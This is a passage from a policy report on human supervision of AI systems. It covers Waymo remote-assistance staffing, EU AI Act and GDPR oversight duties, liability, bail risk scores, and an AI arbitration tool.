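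San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood concluded that Waymo needed more staff and a reserve for emergencies. Waymo promised better training for hotline dispatchers and a system for ranking problems by urgency, but its main remedy was to reduce the number of requests cars send to agents. Wang reported that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting an agent. This may be safe, but it means the number of vehicles per agent can rise either because the cars drive better or because the company lets them contact agents less often.

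### Ratios set by law

A regulator can set the number of supervisors instead of leaving it to the company. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let fully autonomous taxis run without a safety officer on board in designated areas, if the city approves, but require at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Taxis that are not fully autonomous must carry an officer.

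Chinese regulators have since loosened the rule, according to an industry newsletter that Human Progress quotes. The newsletter attributes the original ratio partly to fears for taxi drivers' jobs. It adds that the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai reported 20 vehicles per remote operator in early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of the year.

The table applies each ratio to 3,000 vehicles that operate day and night, with staff working 40 hours a week and taking no leave.

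| Ratio | Vehicles per person on duty | People on duty | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's trial guidelines, 2023 | 3 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | 150 | 630 |
| Pony.ai's target for the end of 2025 | 30 | 100 | 420 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 70 | 290 |

The Chinese rule creates about 14 times as many jobs as Waymo's practice for the same fleet. The jobs aren't identical, however. A Chinese safety officer must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, while Waymo's agents only give advice. (Waymo has a tool for nudging a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used it only in training.)

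### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to tell him how often their remote staff intervene. That number is r in the staffing formula. An outsider can work out that Waymo's agents have at most 1.8 minutes per ride, but without r can't tell whether they give quick answers on most rides or long ones on a few.

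Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is uninformative because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent replies. This is a fair objection, but Waymo could have published the number of requests that agents answered. Motional, another of the seven, instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. The software has evidently improved at passing obstacles, but their smaller share doesn't show that the total number of interactions fell.

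The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than US driving licences. Markey's office objected that road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local US rules and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, with a team in the United States. Location also matters for job forecasts, because a country can have thousands of AI systems on its streets while their supervisors work abroad.

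The average one-way signal delay between vehicle and assistant ranged from 100 milliseconds at one company to at least 300 at another. Waymo's figures were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. Delay probably matters most at Tesla, whose operators can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. The blackout suggests that the queue is a bigger danger than signal delay when agents only answer questions.

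NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there were no crashes. The case makes it hard to accept the assurance every company gave Markey that its vehicles would ignore unsafe advice.

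Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain this error. The more general problem is that a car's software refers a question to a remote agent when it is uncertain, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

Human error is only part of the problem. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The number of violations that involved an agent's answer is not public.

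### Courts and hospitals

The staffing formula also applies to a court or hospital, but few of the taxi figures do. A Waymo agent answers a narrow question in seconds. A research attorney who checks a draft ruling has to know the case, and at 30 minutes per review, the million decisions that needed 39 people would need about 390. A judge or doctor also makes the decision and has to answer for the result, whereas Waymo's agent only advises the car, which decides for itself. The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent reflects how seldom the cars need advice, so it can't be used to estimate how many rulings or prescriptions one person can take responsibility for.

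Driverless vehicle companies can also delay the work. Aurora's trucks pull over safely if no assistant responds, Interiano wrote, and the robotaxi company Zoox takes cars out of service when its remote staff are stretched. Courts and hospitals can delay some decisions, such as a hearing on a contract dispute or a routine prescription, but a defendant waiting for a bail decision may be in jail, and a patient under anaesthetic can't wait when a surgical robot stops.

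Courts and hospitals are both likely to get cases in bursts. Weekend arrests may reach a bail court together on Monday, and a change to a hospital's list of approved drugs could make an AI refer hundreds of prescriptions for human review in an hour. Courts and hospitals will find it harder than Waymo to divide this work among staff, because a judge is assigned to particular cases and a cardiologist can't fill in for an eye surgeon. With fewer people able to review each case, waits will be longer or more staff will be idle.

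The number of jobs can depend more on how quickly someone must respond than on the amount of work. Suppose a small hospital's AI refers 20 prescriptions a day to a person and each takes three minutes. That is 365 hours a year, or 0.3 of a full-time equivalent by the formula. If someone must be ready to answer at any hour, the hospital has to cover 8,760 hours a year, which takes about 5.5 employees at 1,600 hours each. They would be idle for 96% of their time on duty. A hospital that could give the referrals to a pharmacist already on the night shift would do that instead, so the AI would add to the pharmacist's duties without creating a job.

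## Laws, licences and liability that require a responsible person

The law can require a person to supervise an AI decision even when the employer would rather not pay someone to do it. Some laws do this by regulating AI itself. Older licensing laws don't mention AI, but they reserve acts such as prescribing and operating for qualified people. Liability law works less directly, by making someone pay for mistakes. Very few of these rules state how much checking is enough, so their effect on jobs is hard to predict.

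### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between the deployer of a high-risk AI system and its provider, the organisation that develops it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

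These requirements vary with the system's risks and autonomy. A judge can stop a drafting tool by closing it, but a robot that is cutting tissue needs both a stop button and careful engineering so that stopping doesn't leave the patient worse off.

The article sets a minimum number of supervisors for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities. The article sets no minimum for other uses, such as drafting court rulings or reading cancer scans.

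The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms. For an AI that reads scans, a sensible interpretation is that the supervisor can read scans unaided, has learnt how this particular system fails, can reject a finding without a manager's permission, and has enough time and technical help to do so.

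Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. These duties also take staff time, though most of the work is closer to auditing a system than to reviewing individual cases.

Article 26 lets deployers organise the work as they like. A hospital can hire a supervisor or add the duty to a radiologist's existing job, and the article does not require anyone to check every output. The privacy association IAPP describes teams that assume an organisation chart proves they have human oversight. A separate duty to train staff became weaker in July 2026. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the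 AI Act*, they now only have to support the development of that knowledge.

### Which court and medical uses are high-risk

The same July amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The new date depends on whether the system is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, or is on the list of sensitive uses reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*.

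| Use of AI | Legal route | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Doing the same in arbitration and other alternatives to court | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing the risk of reoffending for law enforcement | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare, and health insurance pricing | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
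| Most AI medical devices, including diagnostic software | Product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital could therefore have to supervise its triage software eight months before its scan-reading software. A judge's bail tool would probably fall under the court category, because the entry on reoffending covers systems used by or for law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what does and doesn't fall in the court category. Software that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it only fills in templates for small claims. A tool that reads the facts of a case and picks out the relevant precedents is also high-risk. Software that searches a case-law database by keyword, transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload is not. An AI clerk used the way Los Angeles plans to use one would be a high-risk system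 in a European court.

One exemption covers a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft seems to have missed. A court could avoid the Act's oversight duties by having the judge write and the AI check, rather than the reverse. That would leave more of the work to the judge and create no supervisory job. These examples come from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which the law firm Cuatrecasas notes are not binding. The guidelines leave lawyers' own tools outside the court category because a lawyer does not act on behalf of a court.

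A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, that includes the vast majority of AI devices. It would almost certainly include an AI-guided surgical robot. The July amendment excludes functions that only assist the user or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health. Software that shows a surgeon where to cut is very unlikely to qualify for that exclusion.

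There is a real chance, however, that the duties for medical devices will never take effect, and forecasts of hospital jobs based on the AI Act should allow for it. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would keep AI devices within the AI Act but free them from its requirements for high-risk systems. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the Commission could restore some requirements through later legislation. Members of the European Parliament had tried to make a similar change in the July amendment, but the final deal left it out. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to that attempt because devices would keep the "high-risk" label without any meaningful duties. The Commission's revision is still moving forward. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the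 committee largely kept the proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December.

None of these duties can explain much hiring so far. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that human work shifts towards oversight in experiments, but that this shift is barely visible in labour-market data.

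### The right to human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains.

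An organisation can involve a person in every decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. Or it can automate decisions under one of the exceptions and have someone available for people who object, which usually takes far less labour.

Including a person in every decision works only if that person really takes part, and courts have disagreed about what counts as taking part. In 2021, Uber told a court in Amsterdam that staff investigated each fraud alert from its software, and that two of them had to agree before it closed a driver's account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm. Fountain Court Chambers reports that in 2023 the appeal court instead found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as fully automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that a reviewer must have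 the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA only produced a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. But a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the court treated the score itself as the decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* warns that a bank may no longer be able to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who typically follows the score. Hamburg's privacy regulator saw the same problem with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

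An Austrian court took a more lenient view in September 2025. It accepted a tool that scored jobseekers' prospects because employment advisers kept full authority over the decision, Eurofound reports. (The ruling came too late for the tool, whose data the employment service had already had to delete.)

These rulings are hard to reconcile completely. The Austrian court gave weight to the advisers' authority, while the Court of Justice looked at what banks did with the score. A judge who has full authority to reject AI drafts but accepts 99% of them might still fail a test based on practice. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, though, because the drafts may be good. Better evidence would be whether the judge had the case file and enough time to read it, and whether the bad drafts were among the 1% rejected. None of these cases concerned decisions made in a court or a hospital,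 and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

The number of review jobs depends heavily on whether the review is symbolic or real. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds on each would spend 278 hours, or about 0.15 of a full-time job at 1,800 hours a year. At ten minutes each, the same decisions would need more than nine full-time reviewers.

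A fine can cost far more than employing the nine people. The Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million for suspending or closing drivers' accounts without any human involvement, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. If a reviewer costs €80,000 a year, that would pay for about 10,000 years of a reviewer's work. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber denies ever automating permanent closures. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation.

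### Insurance denials in the United States

Several US states have passed laws specifically about health insurers refusing to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. All five laws in the table have taken effect.

| State law | In effect since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity |
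| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each denial and use independent judgement |

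The rules differ in how much work people must still do. An insurer in Nebraska can let AI do most of the analysis as long as something else also supports the denial, while one in Arizona needs a doctor's own judgement for every denial. All of the rules focus on refusals, so an insurer that lets software approve the easy requests needs clinicians only for the rest.

State insurance laws don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, because a federal law on employee benefits overrides them. Such plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal programme for older people, has its own rule requiring a physician or another suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

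Insurers employed medical directors long before these laws, so the laws mostly protect existing jobs. Nor do the laws guarantee careful review. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, less than half of one doctor's working time over the two months. Spending three minutes on each request would have occupied about 56 doctors.

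### Licences

Licensing laws create demand for supervisors even where no law mentions AI. In every US state, practising medicine without a licence is an offence, and only licensed professionals may prescribe. A surgeon needs a medical licence and a hospital's permission to operate there. A judge must be appointed or elected, and the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before a tribunal "established by law". Software has no such licence, permission or office, so a qualified person has to adopt its prescription or ruling, however good it is.

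Licensing requirements keep the demand for people from falling to zero. Suppose a clinic renews 60,000 prescriptions a year and a doctor spends three minutes on each. That takes 3,000 hours, or 1.9 full-time doctors at 1,600 hours a year. If an AI prepares the renewals and a doctor checks each in a minute, the clinic needs 0.6 of a full-time doctor. Without the licensing requirement the AI could prescribe alone, so the requirement has created 0.6 of a supervisory job. But compared with before the AI, doctors have lost more than a full-time job's worth of work, and an optimistic count of supervisory jobs would leave that loss out.

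Licensing also keeps these jobs local. Waymo can have people in the Philippines advise its cars in Texas, but a US hospital generally can't send its prescriptions to Manila for approval, because whoever approves them needs a US licence. Since qualifying takes years, the supply of supervisors can't grow quickly when demand rises.

Demand for people to supervise AI lasts only as long as the law requires them. Utah has allowed an AI agent from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions, and the exemption has led to a licensing dispute. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients and that complex cases still go to a clinician. After that, the state no longer requires a doctor's approval for ordinary renewals.

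### Who pays for a mistake

When a supervised AI system harms a patient, the patient may have a claim against the supervisor, the employer, the developer or all three. Court rulings about medical AI are still rare, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules.

A doctor is liable for negligence if they did not take the care that a reasonable doctor would have taken. This can include accepting a bad AI recommendation that a competent doctor would have questioned and, as AI gets better, could also include rejecting a good one. Doctors seldom pay the damages themselves, because a malpractice insurer usually pays in the United States and the National Health Service pays for its hospital staff in England. They may still lose time, their reputation or their licence. Judges usually have immunity from such claims.

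Employers are generally liable when their employees are negligent at work. But many American surgeons are not employees of the hospital where they operate, which gives the hospital a possible defence. Employers can also be liable for their own failures, such as buying an unsuitable system or giving one person too many cases to check.

A developer may be liable for a defective product. A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software, including AI, and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the developer was negligent. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

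American law protects developers more. A device maker can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, which shifts responsibility towards the supervising doctor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court also held that the FDA's full approval process blocks many state-law claims against device makers. Clearance, the lighter process that the HYDROS prostate robot went through, generally does not block these claims.

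Developers can also try to avoid liability by contract. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, according to Stanford Law School. Courts don't always enforce such terms against patients, but if they enforced Doctronic's, a patient harmed by a renewal that no doctor had reviewed might have nobody to claim from.

Who pays for errors affects who hires the reviewers. A hospital that expects to pay has a reason to employ its own, while a developer that expects to pay may prefer a central team serving many hospitals. If the cost falls on an individual doctor, neither the hospital nor the developer has much reason to spend money on making the check easier.

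### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the danger that doctor faces in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

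One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots had to take over without warning in a confusing situation. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them hides automation's role, both in the sudden handover and in leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

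A later case shows how unevenly the law can treat an operator and a company. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture and found that it had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The driver was partly to blame, since someone watching the road could probably have stopped the car, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

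There are still good reasons to keep a named person liable. The supervisor is often the only one who sees both the AI's output and the patient or defendant. Liability gives supervisors a reason to read each decision carefully and a strong argument when a manager wants them to work faster. Injured people also know whom to question. If a hospital, a developer and a cloud company share responsibility, each can blame the others.

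Elish's argument is strongest where the supervisor could not realistically have changed the outcome. A doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each denial has no real control, unlike a surgeon who watches the prostate on ultrasound and can stop the jet at any moment. It makes more sense to sue the employer that set the doctor's pace. The law could reasonably hold supervisors liable only if they had the information, time and authority to intervene, and otherwise hold the employer or developer liable. That would also discourage employers from hiring people mainly to take the blame.

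### What institutions would have to provide

A supervisor's most basic need is the power to stop the system. Surgeons already have it at the console, and judges can refuse to use a draft. The AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. Supervisors need time and independence just as much, because the power is worth little if using it counts against them.

Protected time for review is much rarer. The best example in medicine comes from laboratories that look for cancer cells under a microscope. US federal rules let a technician examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and require at least eight hours for that many, or nearly five minutes each. This sets a minimum staffing level. A slide counts as half if the technician views only the areas an imaging system has picked out, so those slides require half the staffing. No comparable limit protects a doctor who reviews AI diagnoses or a judge who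 reviews AI drafts.

Judges have the strongest protection from production targets. The US Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour" and forbids cuts to their pay. The GDPR's protections for data protection officers would suit ordinary employees better. Many organisations must appoint such an officer, who reports to top management, takes no instructions about how to do the job and can't be dismissed or penalised for doing it. The AI Act requires only that AI supervisors have "authority" and "support", but a hospital could give them the same status as data protection officers.

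Incident reporting is much more developed in medicine than in the courts. US hospitals must report deaths linked to a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The EU AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, including those used in courts. American courts rely mainly on appeals, which reveal an AI error only if a party notices it and can afford to challenge it.

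Outside inspectors check products more than the people who supervise them. European assessment bodies examine a medical device before it goes on sale, but they don't visit the hospital to see whether anyone has time to question its output. Transport has independent accident investigators, who established how a Waymo agent answered a question about a school bus. No independent evaluation of Utah's prescription scheme is planned, and Doctronic does not have to publish the results of its own evaluation.

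An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This will create work for auditors, who examine how a company manages the risks of its models. They won't read a draft ruling before a judge signs it or check a patient's prescription, so their jobs don't belong in a count of people who supervise individual decisions.

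## Courts, bail and arbitration

In a courtroom, the person responsible for an AI-assisted decision is usually a judge, whose job existed before AI. Courts have worked this way longest in bail hearings, where a *pretrial risk score* estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or face a new charge if released. Most of these scores come from simple points formulas rather than modern AI, but they are still useful evidence because researchers have followed thousands of cases in which a judge could accept or reject a computed recommendation. There is little comparable evidence yet on AI-drafted rulings.

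### From an arrest to a judge's order

New Jersey largely gave up cash bail on 1 January 2017. Its courts now use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, software calculates a score for people charged on a warrant, who are taken to jail, but not for those charged on a summons, who go home with a court date.

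The formula uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier convictions for minor, serious or violent offences, any missed court dates in the past two years or before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each fact adds points, which the software converts into two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6.

For example, a 21-year-old might have a pending charge, one earlier conviction for a serious but non-violent offence, and one missed hearing last year. On the scale for new criminal activity, the published formula gives 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total, 7 points out of 13, converts to a score of 5. On the scale for missing court, the same person gets 4 points out of 7, which converts to a score of 4. A separate flag marks a raised risk of violence.

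A second automated step combines these results with the current charge to produce a recommendation. Recommendations range from release with text-message reminders, through regular contact with court staff and home detention with an electronic monitor, to no release. Charges of murder, rape, robbery or escape lead to a "no release" recommendation whatever the scores. Staff of the state's Pretrial Services Program give the recommendation to a judge, who also considers arguments from the prosecution and defence. The judge must normally decide within 48 hours of the person's arrival in jail.

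The judge can choose to release someone against the recommendation, but can detain someone only if the prosecutor files a motion, and must otherwise order release. In 2017, prosecutors filed 19,366 of these motions. Judges ruled on 14,016 and refused 43% of those. The 43% doesn't measure how often judges overrode the score, because prosecutors may have sought detention for people with low scores.

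A defendant can appeal against detention within seven days, on a fast track that limits each side's brief to eight pages. The state's Supreme Court can also change the system's recommendations for all defendants, which a judge reviewing one case at a time cannot do. In May 2017, it made the recommendations stricter for some gun charges because of concerns that the score underestimated the danger.

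The scores sort defendants by risk. In answers to state legislators in 2026, the New Jersey Judiciary reported that fewer than 12% of released defendants with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge before trial, compared with more than 61% of those with the highest. Still, nearly four in ten of the highest-scoring defendants whom judges released were not charged again. Releasing one of them is not necessarily a mistake, and a judge can't tell from the score alone which ones are safe to release.

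### Who New Jersey hired

New Jersey is a good test of whether a risk score creates jobs, because the state built its Pretrial Services Program from scratch. Before the reform, the Judiciary forecast that it would need 400 new employees. By the end of 2017 it had 267, and in January 2025 it had filled 398 posts.

Very few of these jobs exist because of the risk score. The forecast covered both administering risk assessments and monitoring defendants after release, and the Judiciary then automated the calculation of the score. If an officer needed half an hour per defendant to check the record and prepare the recommendation, the 44,319 people charged on warrants in 2017 would have taken about 22,000 hours. At 1,600 hours a year, that is 14 full-time equivalents, or 5% of the staff. At two hours per defendant, it would be 55 full-time equivalents, or about a fifth of the staff.

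Monitoring accounts for most of the rest. At one common level, an officer speaks to the defendant by phone every other week and meets them in person every other week. These officers supervise people on release, not the software.

Later figures also suggest that the score was not driving the hiring, because the program grew while fewer people were scored. The number of people charged on warrants, and therefore scored, fell from 44,319 in 2017 to just over 37,000 in 2024. Meanwhile, the number on monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in 2025. Staffing grew by about half between the end of 2017 and January 2025, although the two counts may not define staff in the same way.

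The New Jersey Judiciary (2023) attributed the growth in monitoring to trial delays that followed the pandemic and a shortage of judges. Each officer now has about 115 defendants. The Judiciary wants another $12.4 million a year to staff the program fully, with about $11.6 million of that for salaries, including pay increases. Assuming each post costs $100,000, the salary money would pay for at most 116 more people and reduce the caseload to about 89 defendants per officer.

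The reform also created 20 judgeships, at a cost of $9.3 million. They were needed mainly because a constitutional amendment allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants, which required thousands of detention hearings. New Jersey could have held the same hearings without any score. The score itself accounts for somewhere between zero and a few dozen jobs in a state of over nine million people, and most of those jobs involve preparing recommendations, not challenging them.

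### When judges disagree with the score

Early research raised hopes that algorithms would greatly improve bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and co-authors trained a machine-learning model on arrests in New York City. They estimated that following its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates came from a simulation in which the model replaced the judge, whereas in practice courts gave judges an algorithm's scores and let them decide.

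In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted judges to divert the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound, non-violent offenders to other punishments. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, and for defendants on either side of the cut-off. The scores led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

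One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, which is a legitimate consideration in sentencing that the score doesn't include. A study that measured only reoffending would count these overrides as mistakes. A supervisor can therefore disagree with an algorithm even when its prediction is right, because the supervisor has other aims to weigh.

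Kentucky changed its bail law in 2011 to recommend release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Judges can use overrides to correct the algorithm's errors, but overrides also allow judges' own biases to affect bail decisions.

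In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky cases that came with a recommendation to cases that did not. A recommendation of leniency raised the share of lenient decisions in borderline cases by about 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the official recommendation is easier to defend than one who acted alone. This complicates the idea that liability keeps supervisors careful, because a supervisor who fears blame may find it safest to agree with the machine.

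In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied which overrides improve on the algorithm. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so their method relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone, and the people they release show roughly how the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers could then compare each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made while releasing the same share of people.

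"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion," a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to vivid events. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a court can't assume that another reviewer will improve its decisions, because the result depends heavily on who the reviewer is. The court would need to measure each reviewer's record to find out.

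A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had different results. The court used case numbers to decide whether a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and co-authors, 2023) analysed 1,891 cases and found that the score had little effect on judges' decisions overall. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, 2025) analysed the trial further and found that seeing the score did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A language model tested in the same paper also did worse than the judge, although today's models are much stronger.

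The two results conflict less than they appear to. Angelova and co-authors studied overrides by many judges and held the release rate constant, whereas the Wisconsin trial covered one county and counted unnecessary cash bail as an error. An algorithm can be better at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail too often. The Wisconsin trial has the stronger design because it randomised who saw the score, but its sample is small and it can't show whether a minority of judges elsewhere would have done better still. Neither study justifies a general claim about whether people improve on algorithms.

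### An AI that drafts awards

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts in writing AI into its procedures. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards in construction disputes for a human to sign, became available for cases begun after 3 November 2025, according to Gowling WLG. It initially took only two-party disputes that an arbitrator could settle on documents, without live witnesses. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and website set out who does what.

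| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties check the summaries and correct them |
| Case overview | Writes a timeline and a list of the key issues | The parties comment for the arbitrator's benefit |
| Appointment | Selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster | The arbitrator discloses any conflict of interest, and a party may object |
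| Analysis | Analyses each key issue | The arbitrator edits the issues and gives the AI feedback |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part, then signs |

Oddly, the AI selects the person who will supervise it, and it also chooses the replacement if the association removes that person after an objection. There is no sign in the rules that the software favours arbitrators who agree with it, but an arbitrator who depends on future appointments might worry that it does. Choosing at random from the qualified people on the roster would remove this worry and take little effort.

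The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The rules set no minimum review time, but the fee roughly limits how long an arbitrator can spend on a case. A claimant pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour and the association kept nothing, that would pay for just over six hours. At that rate, a thousand cases a year would provide full-time work for fewer than four arbitrators.

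The association said in its 2025 questions and answers that faster cases could mean more work for its arbitrators. This is possible, but if the tool cut an arbitrator's hours per case by 35%, in line with the cost saving the association advertises, the number of cases would have to rise by 54% just to keep total hours the same. The association's website names nine arbitrators for the tool, established practitioners for whom this is a new duty. One of them, Pipkin, describes in *From Skeptic to Steward* joining a group of construction lawyers who tested the tool's outputs every week for part of 2025.

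According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The savings advertised until then therefore came from tests. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers interested but reluctant to be the first to use it.

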